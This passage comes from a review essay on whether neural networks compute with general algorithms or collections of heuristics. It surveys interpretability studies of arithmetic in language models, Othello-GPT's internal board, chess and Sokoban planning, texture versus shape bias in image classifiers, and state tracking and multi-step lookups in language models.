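Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a model can give a wrong answer even when it contains a sound procedure, because other signals outweigh that procedure's contribution. A reliable adder that feeds an unreliable conversion fits this picture. We may therefore need to ask whether a model uses an algorithm for each step of a task, not only for each task.

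Results copied from weekday questions came out as numbers 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, while the steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0. The 28 neurons clearly matter for these questions, but Feucht and colleagues do not claim to know how the model numbers the days.

There is also little reason to assume that other models work the same way. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They searched for directions in the residual stream that control the answers to sums and subtractions up to 99. The 11 directions that best matched Fourier features produced 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma.

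Gemma seems to have the whole answer before it writes the first digit. For pairs of answers that start with the same digit, such as 52 and 57, replacing one stored number with the other along directions that barely affect the current digit made the next digit match the new number in 78 per cent of cases. This doesn't explain what form the stored number takes. Juan and colleagues took their measurements in layer 43 of 48, close to the output, so they can't rule out that the model uses circles in earlier layers.

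The helix also explains less outside addition and subtraction. When Kantamneni and Tegmark had GPT-J multiply by 1.5, the helix formula recovered 5.16 of a possible 7.86 in the answer's logit, while a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions recovered 6.65. The model must therefore use some structure in its numbers that the helix leaves out.

Errors in longer multiplications may show what that structure shares with addition. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 problems to five small models. They started from an earlier finding that mistakes in ten-digit addition are often off by one and cluster where the amount carried from the right is close to a whole number. That pattern did not hold for multiplication. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, it predicted errors on two-digit problems less accurately than a flat average would.

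Instead, 92.7 per cent of that model's 3,542 wrong tens digits had the same parity as the right digit. Chance would give about 44 per cent, since four of the nine possible wrong digits match the right one in parity. Separate circles could produce such errors, because a digit is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 5. If the model gets the first remainder right and the second wrong, the digit is off by an even amount.

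Two other Qwen models showed a weaker effect, at 68 and 70 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B and a small Gemma model showed none. The Llama result counts against this explanation, because the best evidence for circles in addition comes from a larger Llama model. But it is not decisive, because Llama-3.2-3B got only a quarter of the problems right and stores numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers. They propose patching and probing next, to test whether the parity signal survives inside the network when the digit is lost.

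## Othello and chess: a model of the board or rules about moves?

To answer "six months after August", Llama has to hold one intermediate number, 14. A network that follows a board game from a written list of moves has to track much more, because a single move can change several squares. Researchers call an internal record of the board a world model if the network uses it to produce its output. A world model seems to be evidence of an algorithm, since the rules of a game fix exactly how one position leads to the next. The most closely studied case, a small transformer trained on Othello, does have a model of the board, but it seems to use rules that are sometimes wrong to fill it in.

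### Predicting legal moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must go on an empty square and enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the same colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and a game has at most 60 moves.

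Letters name the rows and numbers the columns. At the start black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. Black can open at C5, which turns D5 black because it lies between C5 and E5. White is left with only E4 and can reply at C4, C6 or E6, enclosing D4, D5 or E5 respectively. According to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), an average move turns over 2.2 discs, so by the middle of a game a disc's colour can depend on many earlier moves.

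Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of the squares played and learned to predict the next move. It was never given the board or the rules, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. Because the moves were random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

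On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, or about once in 170 games. An untrained copy chose an illegal move 93 per cent of the time. A copy trained on about 112,000 championship games, where the players were trying to win, did so 5.17 per cent of the time.

Othello-GPT could not have achieved this result by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

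### Finding a board inside the network

Li and colleagues looked for a board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal vectors. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one extra layer of their own got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that was hard to extract.

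Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board by labelling each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, against 75 per cent with black and white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and swapping all the colours turns black's legal moves into white's, so the same rules about "mine" and "yours" can work for both players. A disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which is why the linear probe for black did worse.

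A probe could still reach high accuracy without information about flips, because a disc that has never been flipped has the colour of the player who placed it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measured the accuracy of a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips. It got 80 per cent of squares right, better than the linear black-and-white probe. The "mine" and "yours" probe reached 99 per cent and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the corresponding baseline and a perfect score, so the network must also represent the effects of flips.

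To test whether the network uses this board, both teams edited it. Li and colleagues adjusted the internal vectors until their probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer. The teams then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The table gives the average number of errors per position.

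| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, position reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc, position unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change one disc by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most convincing because no sequence of legal moves leads to those positions. The network could not have learned what to play in them by memorizing sequences, so it must work out the legal moves from the stored board.

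An edit can also replace the whole board. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network and overwrote its entire internal vector after one layer with a vector built from a board in a different game. When Baldwin did this after layer 4 or 5, most predicted moves fitted the new board. When the edit came after an earlier layer, the network largely went back to predicting moves for the original game, because later layers could still read the original moves through attention. When it came after a later layer, the new vector lacked information that the network needed to find legal moves.

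The result also appears in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a one-layer network represents the board without using it, while a four-layer network behaves much like the eight-layer one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. The models' error rates were under 0.1 per cent when predicting one move and 2.8 to 6.2 per cent when predicting two in a row. Yuan and Søgaard report that the models learned similar features of the board. This makes the board representation less likely to be a quirk of one design, but changing a model's predictions by editing that representation would be stronger evidence that the model uses it.

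Othello-GPT's internal model of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about move 30, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that ignores most of the board may be enough. But editing the internal model late in the game still changed the network's moves as expected, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the model.

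### Why eight layers cannot replay the game

The obvious way to compute the board is to start from the opening position and apply one move at a time. A transformer processes all the moves at once, and in each layer a position in the sequence can read only what earlier positions had computed by the end of the previous layer. If the network finishes the board for move 1 in layer 1, it can finish the board for move 2 in layer 2, and so on up to move 59 in layer 59. Othello-GPT has eight layers, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg note that this method would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

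The parallel adder uses an exact shortcut to avoid the same problem with carries, but none of the Othello studies describes a comparable one for flips. Without such a shortcut, the network has to work from earlier boards that it has only partly computed.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes how attention might compute the board state. Most attention heads attend to either the current player's earlier moves or the opponent's. They copy the colour of each square from those earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square.

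In one game, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. At move 19, attention corrected it, apparently by drawing on move 16, when D3 had flipped. Maar's simplified version of this mechanism, which Maar calls a rough approximation, predicted the attention layers' colour outputs with 82 per cent accuracy.

### A rule that misfires

Attention can carry old colours forward, but the network also has to work out what the latest move changed. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one instance in detail. In one game, the case study found that the network could not tell who owned C4 after its first layer, and correctly classified it as "theirs" after the second. ("Theirs" means the player who has just moved, because the labels refer to the player about to move.)

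One neuron supplied about 37 per cent of this change. It responds mainly to a disc on A4 and implements this rule: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is a sensible guess that the disc captured down the column, since a disc placed on A4, on the top edge, must capture along the top row, down the column or along a diagonal. Only about 60 per cent of the neuron's activation came from A4, so the rule explains 20 to 25 per cent of the change.

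One layer earlier, the network checks that B4 is not empty. Three attention heads pass on whether B4 appeared before A4 in the list of moves. If it did not, another neuron fires and stops the first one from firing.

In 13 of 50 games, B4 or C4 did not belong to the player who had just taken A4. In six of these, one of the squares was empty and the neuron did not fire, as the rule requires. In the other seven, at least one of the two squares belonged to the opponent, because the disc on A4 had captured in another direction. The neuron fired anyway and pushed the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake in all seven games, by layer 4 at the latest, counting from 0.

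This behavior fits the bag-of-heuristics view, since a narrow rule is often right and other rules outweigh it when it is wrong. But one neuron in 50 games is a small sample, and the study uses it only to support a conjecture that the network computes the whole board this way.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

The case study was part of a 2024 research project that also covered how the network works out legal moves from the board. A square is legal if a line of one to six opposing discs runs from it to one of the player's own. Each playable square has 15 to 18 of these line patterns, which differ in direction and length. By the project's count, the whole board has 1,036.

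The researchers compared each neuron's activity with these patterns on 60,000 positions. They used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a neuron fires exactly when one of its patterns is present. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99, each detecting patterns that make a move on one particular square legal. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6 per cent.

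These shares are probably too low, because the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play because they are full from the start. If no neuron matched those 76, the shares are about 81 and 98 per cent.

The neurons had surprisingly little effect on the output. Switching off a detector in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average and raised that of other moves by 0.03 per cent. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since the training data made every legal move equally likely.

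Small effects are to be expected if several neurons detect the same pattern, or if a square is legal along two lines at once.

The project also found patterns that look more like rules of thumb. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have passed, which helps because a corner move can't be legal in the first few turns and often is near the end. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains one compact algorithm.

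### Testing the rules on a larger scale

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained over 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may depend on longer combinations of squares or do something that rules describe poorly.

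They then ran a more selective ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose one diagonal and one straight pattern that make it legal, and switched off all the neurons linked to one of them. The square's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when the other pattern did.

The contrast was sharper away from the centre. For the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4 block, the move's probability dropped below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the targeted cases and 0.8 per cent of the other cases. So the neurons do detect particular patterns. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways to predict it.

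Maar tested rules for flips and got a worse result. Each rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip. One neuron, for example, seemed to flip the discs on a diagonal ending at C2. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed the others in the layer at their average activity. The network flipped discs no more accurately than when Maar fixed every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that few were fixed.

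Maar calls this only mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules, because the test covered one family of rules and the code may have had a bug. The test was also stricter than the ablation by Singh and colleagues, since it checked whether the matching neurons can do the job alone rather than whether removing them does specific damage.

The two studies also looked at different stages of the computation. Singh and colleagues found that neurons in layers 5 and 6, where the network picks out legal moves, were the easiest to describe with rules. They suggest that earlier layers build the board in a more distributed way. Single-neuron rules may therefore work well for describing how the network finds legal moves from the board but not how it computes which discs flip.

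### How a real board can come from approximate rules

Othello-GPT can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. The edits show that the network stores a board and uses it, but not how it computes that board. A network can build an accurate board from many unreliable updates if later ones correct earlier ones.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper. Several layers gradually write the board there, while other layers read the partial board to fill in more squares or predict a move. This fits Baldwin's finding that the network undoes an early edit. It also explains why Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had to edit several layers to change the network's predictions reliably.

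The two stages differ in whether a short description is known to generate all the rules. One sentence about lines of opposing discs generates all 1,036 legal-move patterns, and each pattern gives the right answer if the board is correct. The detectors are therefore much like the local checks in the parallel adder, and calling them a bag of heuristics understates how systematic they are. The case for heuristics is much stronger for the flips, because nobody has found a short description that generates those rules, and the A4 rule can be wrong even when the network correctly represents which squares are empty.

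Approximate flips could also explain why Othello-GPT, despite its 25 million weights, occasionally makes an illegal move, while a short program that follows the rules never does. The 0.01 per cent error rate counts only the network's top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. The accuracy of the board probes also drops near the end.

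Boards late in the game depend on the longest histories of flips, so approximate updates should do worst there. The 2024 project proposed tracing individual illegal moves back to the rules that failed, which would test this explanation directly.

Training data also matters. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that the version of the model trained on championship games can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Therefore, even if researchers can read the board from a network's activations, the network may not generalise from it.

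### Chess and looking ahead

Tracking a chess board is easier than tracking an Othello board in one respect, because pieces never change colour and most moves affect only two squares. Karvonen (2024) trained language models to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes could read the board from the models' internal vectors, and editing that board changed the moves they played. Like Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, Karvonen labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead labelled pieces as white or black in its probes of chess models. Li's linear probes failed with fixed colours in Othello, so a low score from such probes would not show that a model lacks a board.

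A network can predict legal moves from the current board alone, but choosing good moves may require looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the transformer in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, looks ahead without the search program that normally runs on top of it. The transformer has one position for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch the activity of a single square.

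In tactical puzzles, patching had an unusually large effect when applied to the square where the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, would land. A probe could also predict that second move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line of play. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. This is evidence of look-ahead in positions chosen because they require it, but it does not show that the network compares many lines of play as a search program would.

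Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provides more direct evidence of a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning. Probes of its internal state could predict which way it would later push boxes from different squares, and editing these internal plans changed what it did. The agent extended its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which resembles a known search method.

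The Sokoban agent's design may make a compact procedure easier to learn. Its layers apply the same weights at every square, so one rule for extending a path works across the grid. Othello-GPT received squares as unrelated tokens and had to learn separate detectors for each square.

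## Image classifiers: shape or a tally of local patches?

The rules of Othello determine exactly which discs turn over, but nobody has written an exact rule for telling a cat from a dog. Without such a rule, there is no correct algorithm to compare an image classifier against, so the dispute is about the narrower question of whether the network combines the parts of an object into a whole or adds up evidence from small details wherever they appear in the picture.

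Much of this research uses convolutional networks, the standard design for vision in the 2010s, and ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network responds to a small square of pixels. Units in each later layer combine the outputs of neighbouring units in the layer before, so they respond to larger areas of the image. On the traditional account, early layers detect edges, later ones detect parts such as wheels, and the last ones recognise a car from its parts.

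### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested whether classifying ImageNet images requires that last step. They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced most of the operations that combine neighbouring units with ones that read a single position. In the resulting BagNets, no unit takes input from a patch more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covers about 2 per cent of the picture.

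A BagNet scores each patch for every class and averages the scores:

score(c) = [s(c, patch 1) + s(c, patch 2) + … + s(c, patch N)] / N

The position of a patch does not affect a BagNet's result. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore give the network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. This makes a BagNet a bag of heuristics almost by construction, although a deep network still computes each patch's score, possibly in a complicated way.

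With 33-pixel patches, the network's top five guesses included the right class for 87.6 per cent of images. With 17-pixel patches they did so for 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the rise of deep learning in vision. Earlier classifiers that counted hand-designed local features had reached at most 75 per cent. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of an image.

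Because BagNets add up the scores of individual patches, it is easy to see which patches decided an answer. BagNets recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple. These rules work on most photographs in the collection but fail when a detail appears in a picture of something else.

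### Comparing BagNets with standard networks

Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that standard networks work in a similar way. They scrambled images with a method that keeps local patterns but destroys the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found the scrambled images much harder. The method does not work on ResNets, so this result covers only one type of network.

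Another test was to hide several distant regions of an image at once. If a network only adds up local scores, its output should change by the sum of the changes from hiding each region alone. VGG-16 came close to this for regions more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more, so they must combine information across the image to some extent.

Brendel and Bethge then hid the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet relied on most, and ResNet-50's average probability for its preferred class fell to 0.26. It fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55 when they chose the squares with four standard methods that had access to ResNet-50's internals. The two networks depend on the same regions, but they could still combine them differently. The researchers conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

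### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. Networks did much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes, but this might reflect unfamiliarity, since silhouettes look nothing like the training photographs. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface pattern of another. For an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64 per cent.

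The full test had 1,280 images and 16 categories. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2 per cent.

To test whether the network's design caused this preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This made surface patterns useless for classification but mostly kept the shapes. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The table shows the percentage of images for which the right class was among the top five guesses, for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

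| Network | Original photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |

A network that tallies small patches classifies ordinary photographs nearly as well as ResNet-50 but does far worse on repainted ones. The same ResNet-50 design can thus learn to rely on either local patterns or larger structures, depending on which helps it classify its training images. What it learned from repainted images also transferred better. It scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, while the network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4 per cent on repainted ones.

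### The role of training data

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to random cropping, which engineers usually use to make training data more varied. Some crops are as small as 8 per cent of the photograph, so they may show a cat's fur but not its outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

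Hermann and colleagues then combined larger random crops with blur, noise and colour changes, applied these more often and trained for longer. This raised the shape bias to 62.2 per cent without any repainting, but ordinary top-guess accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) also found that a higher shape bias went with lower ImageNet accuracy, and that the bias did not explain how well models handled other kinds of image. Texture is useful on ImageNet, so training for accuracy on it does little to stop models using texture.

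The networks also had more information about shape than their answers showed. Linear probes on one of ResNet-50's last layers identified the shape category in 66 per cent of cue-conflict images, against about 6 per cent by chance, and the texture in 81 per cent. Accuracy on shape fell in the layer just before the output. A network with a low shape bias may therefore still represent shape but give it little weight in its final layers.

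### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict images favour texture. The texture often fills the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence across the picture gets more evidence for texture. The texture also contains pieces of shape, such as contours. Human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have pushed them towards shape.

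They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. They weakened texture by smoothing away fine surface detail. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into nine tiles and shuffling them. Shuffling 36 smaller tiles also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and a vision transformer applies attention to a grid of image patches.

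| | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| Vision transformer | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. By their own measure, the smoothing removed only about half of the fine detail, so the networks may depend on texture more than the table suggests. They also chose most of the photographs from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which probably made that network look sturdier.

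The result challenges the word "texture" more than the idea of a local tally, because an ear's outline fits inside a small patch and a network can count ears without checking whether they sit on a head. The shuffling results are also consistent with a local tally. Cutting an image into nine tiles leaves about 44 per cent of 33-pixel patches whole, but cutting it into 36 leaves about 3 per cent, so even a BagNet should lose much more accuracy from the finer cut.

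In the same tests, networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. Findings about which features convolutional networks rely on therefore partly reflect the use of photographs of everyday objects.

### Problems with a single score

The shape-bias formula also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent, and the other does so in 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, although the second identifies each cue ten times as often. A model can also raise its score just by getting worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they stored networks' weights with less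 and less precision. Accuracy fell, while shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose.

A new test uses 20 classes in which either shape or texture is distinctive, and presents the cues in purer form. It ranks the right answer among all the classes a network knows, not just the old test's 16 categories. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or essentially neutral, on the new one. People also agreed much more about what the new texture images showed.

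However, Kim and colleagues judged the new test partly by whether it gave higher shape scores to networks whose training was meant to encourage use of shape, which assumes the training worked. The drop from 0.77 to 0.49 shows that the measured bias depends heavily on the test, but not that 0.49 is the true value.

### Larger and vision-language models

On the original cue-conflict test, newer models score much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to human shape preference up to that time. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators as classifiers and found a shape bias of 99 per cent for Google's Imagen, 93 per cent for Stable Diffusion and 92 per cent for Parti.

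Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, fall in between. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found shape biases of roughly 53 to 74 per cent when these models chose from a list of categories. Changing only the wording of the question moved one model's score between 49 and 72 per cent. Instructions affect people too. In the original experiments, telling them to ignore shape lowered their score from 96 to about 70 per cent. A vision-language model's score therefore describes its response to a particular question rather than a fixed way of seeing.

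Higher scores on this test did not carry over to silhouettes. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on images reduced to white silhouettes on a black background. On 100 ImageNet classes, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 17.1 per cent. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79 to 49 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78 to 23, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65 to 53. The silhouettes were at most 200 pixels across, and Baranwal and colleagues accept that low resolution may explain some errors. Silhouettes are also unfamiliar to the models, the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use cue conflicts.

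*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tested models on patterns that can be classified only from how the whole image is connected, because no small region reveals the answer. Seven models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12 and 33 per cent on the easiest level, no better than guessing. Newer models may do better.

### The same pieces, two objects

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a network tallies patches, which none of the experiments above does. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. One that merely added up scores for the pieces would give both pictures the same answer, so it would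 never get credit. Guessing among the nine categories would get both right about 1 per cent of the time.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, top guess (%) | Both arrangements recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41 | 3 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55 | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61 | 6 |
| Vision transformer trained on class labels | 76 | 24 |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on captions | 75 | 78 |

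ResNet-50 scored 17 per cent, so it makes some use of how the parts are arranged, but does so poorly. Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised the shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. The networks trained this way had apparently learned to ignore surface patterns without learning much about how parts fit together.

The last two rows compare transformers of the same size and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. Only the one trained on captions usually recognises both objects, so one cannot tell from benchmark accuracy which of the two methods a network uses. Attention lets every patch exchange information with every other, but the network trained on labels made little use of this.

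Doshi and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels that recognised both objects in 61 per cent of pairs. When they restricted attention in its middle layers to nearby patches, its score dropped sharply. When they restricted attention to distant patches instead, the score barely changed. DINOv2 therefore relies on comparisons across the image, which a tally of local patches does not include.

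## Multi-step reasoning in language models

A vision model like DINOv2 produces its whole answer in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so it can carry out a chain of steps inside one pass or write the steps down and read them back. Either way, it could be applying a general procedure or combining rules that happen to lead to the right answer. These two possibilities are easiest to tell apart on a puzzle whose possible solutions researchers can list in advance.

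### Keeping track of three items

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to follow lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five items and to give the order after each one. A short list for three items might be:

| Move | Order afterwards | Swaps needed for the move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABC | |
| 1. Swap the first two | BAC | 1 |
| 2. Bring the last to the front | CBA | 2 |
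| 3. Swap the last two | CAB | 1 |
| 4. Swap the first two | ACB | 1 |

The table applies one move at a time. A transformer that did this would need about one layer per move, which is also why Othello-GPT can't replay a game. Most of the models had 12 layers, and the researchers found no sign of this method.

Some models instead combined neighbouring moves before applying them. Moves 1 and 2 together exchange the first and last items. Moves 3 and 4 together bring the last item to the front. Combining these two pairs turns ABC into CBA and then ACB, which is correct. The method works because the grouping of the moves doesn't affect the outcome. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need only seven layers. This is the associative algorithm, and like the parallel adder it is exact.

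Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is called its parity. Moves 1, 3 and 4 each take an odd number of swaps, so the total is odd and the final order must be ACB, BAC or CBA. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the moves, so a few early layers can compute it for the whole list. The models then combined moves in pairs to find the information that parity leaves out. With three items, they stored this as one of three groups, for example ABC/BAC, CAB/ACB and BCA/CBA. If the total is odd and the group is CAB/ACB, the final order is ACB. Li and colleagues call parity a heuristic. It is never wrong, but on its own it only rules out half the possible orders.

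The two kinds of model differed in their early layers. In the counting models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, but the order only from much later ones. Some of their early attention heads also attended mainly to the odd moves. For three items, the strongest such head showed this preference significantly at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most about 3 per cent for any head in an associative model. In both kinds of model, each further layer made the full order readable for much longer lists, as expected if the models combine moves in pairs.

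The difference also affected how far the models generalised. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training lists and then failed abruptly, but the associative models usually handled longer lists. When a counting model failed, it often still had the parity right. Li and colleagues suspect that the second half of the counting method is brittle and may rely partly on memorisation. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods, so the task and the model's design do not determine the method.

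With three items, there is also a shorter exact method, which counts odd moves and keeps a running count of rotations modulo three. It needs the same number of layers however long the list is, but no model showed signs of using it. The researchers caution that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a particular method. They also don't know whether models use the same methods to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

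Tracking objects in ordinary text often doesn't require working through every update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how updates interact. If a story puts a key in a drawer and later in a bag, a model can find the key by looking up its last mentioned location. If two people swap what they are holding, the result depends on what each held before. A model that tracks objects well in most stories may therefore be using a lookup rule that would fail on swaps.

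### Two lookups in one pass

A model can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it can rely on a learned association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. Direct connections also ran from Dallas to Austin.

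To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. An association between Dallas and Austin can't produce that answer, so part of the model's computation looks up the capital of whichever state is represented internally. The lookup worked less readily for some replacements that were not US states, which needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

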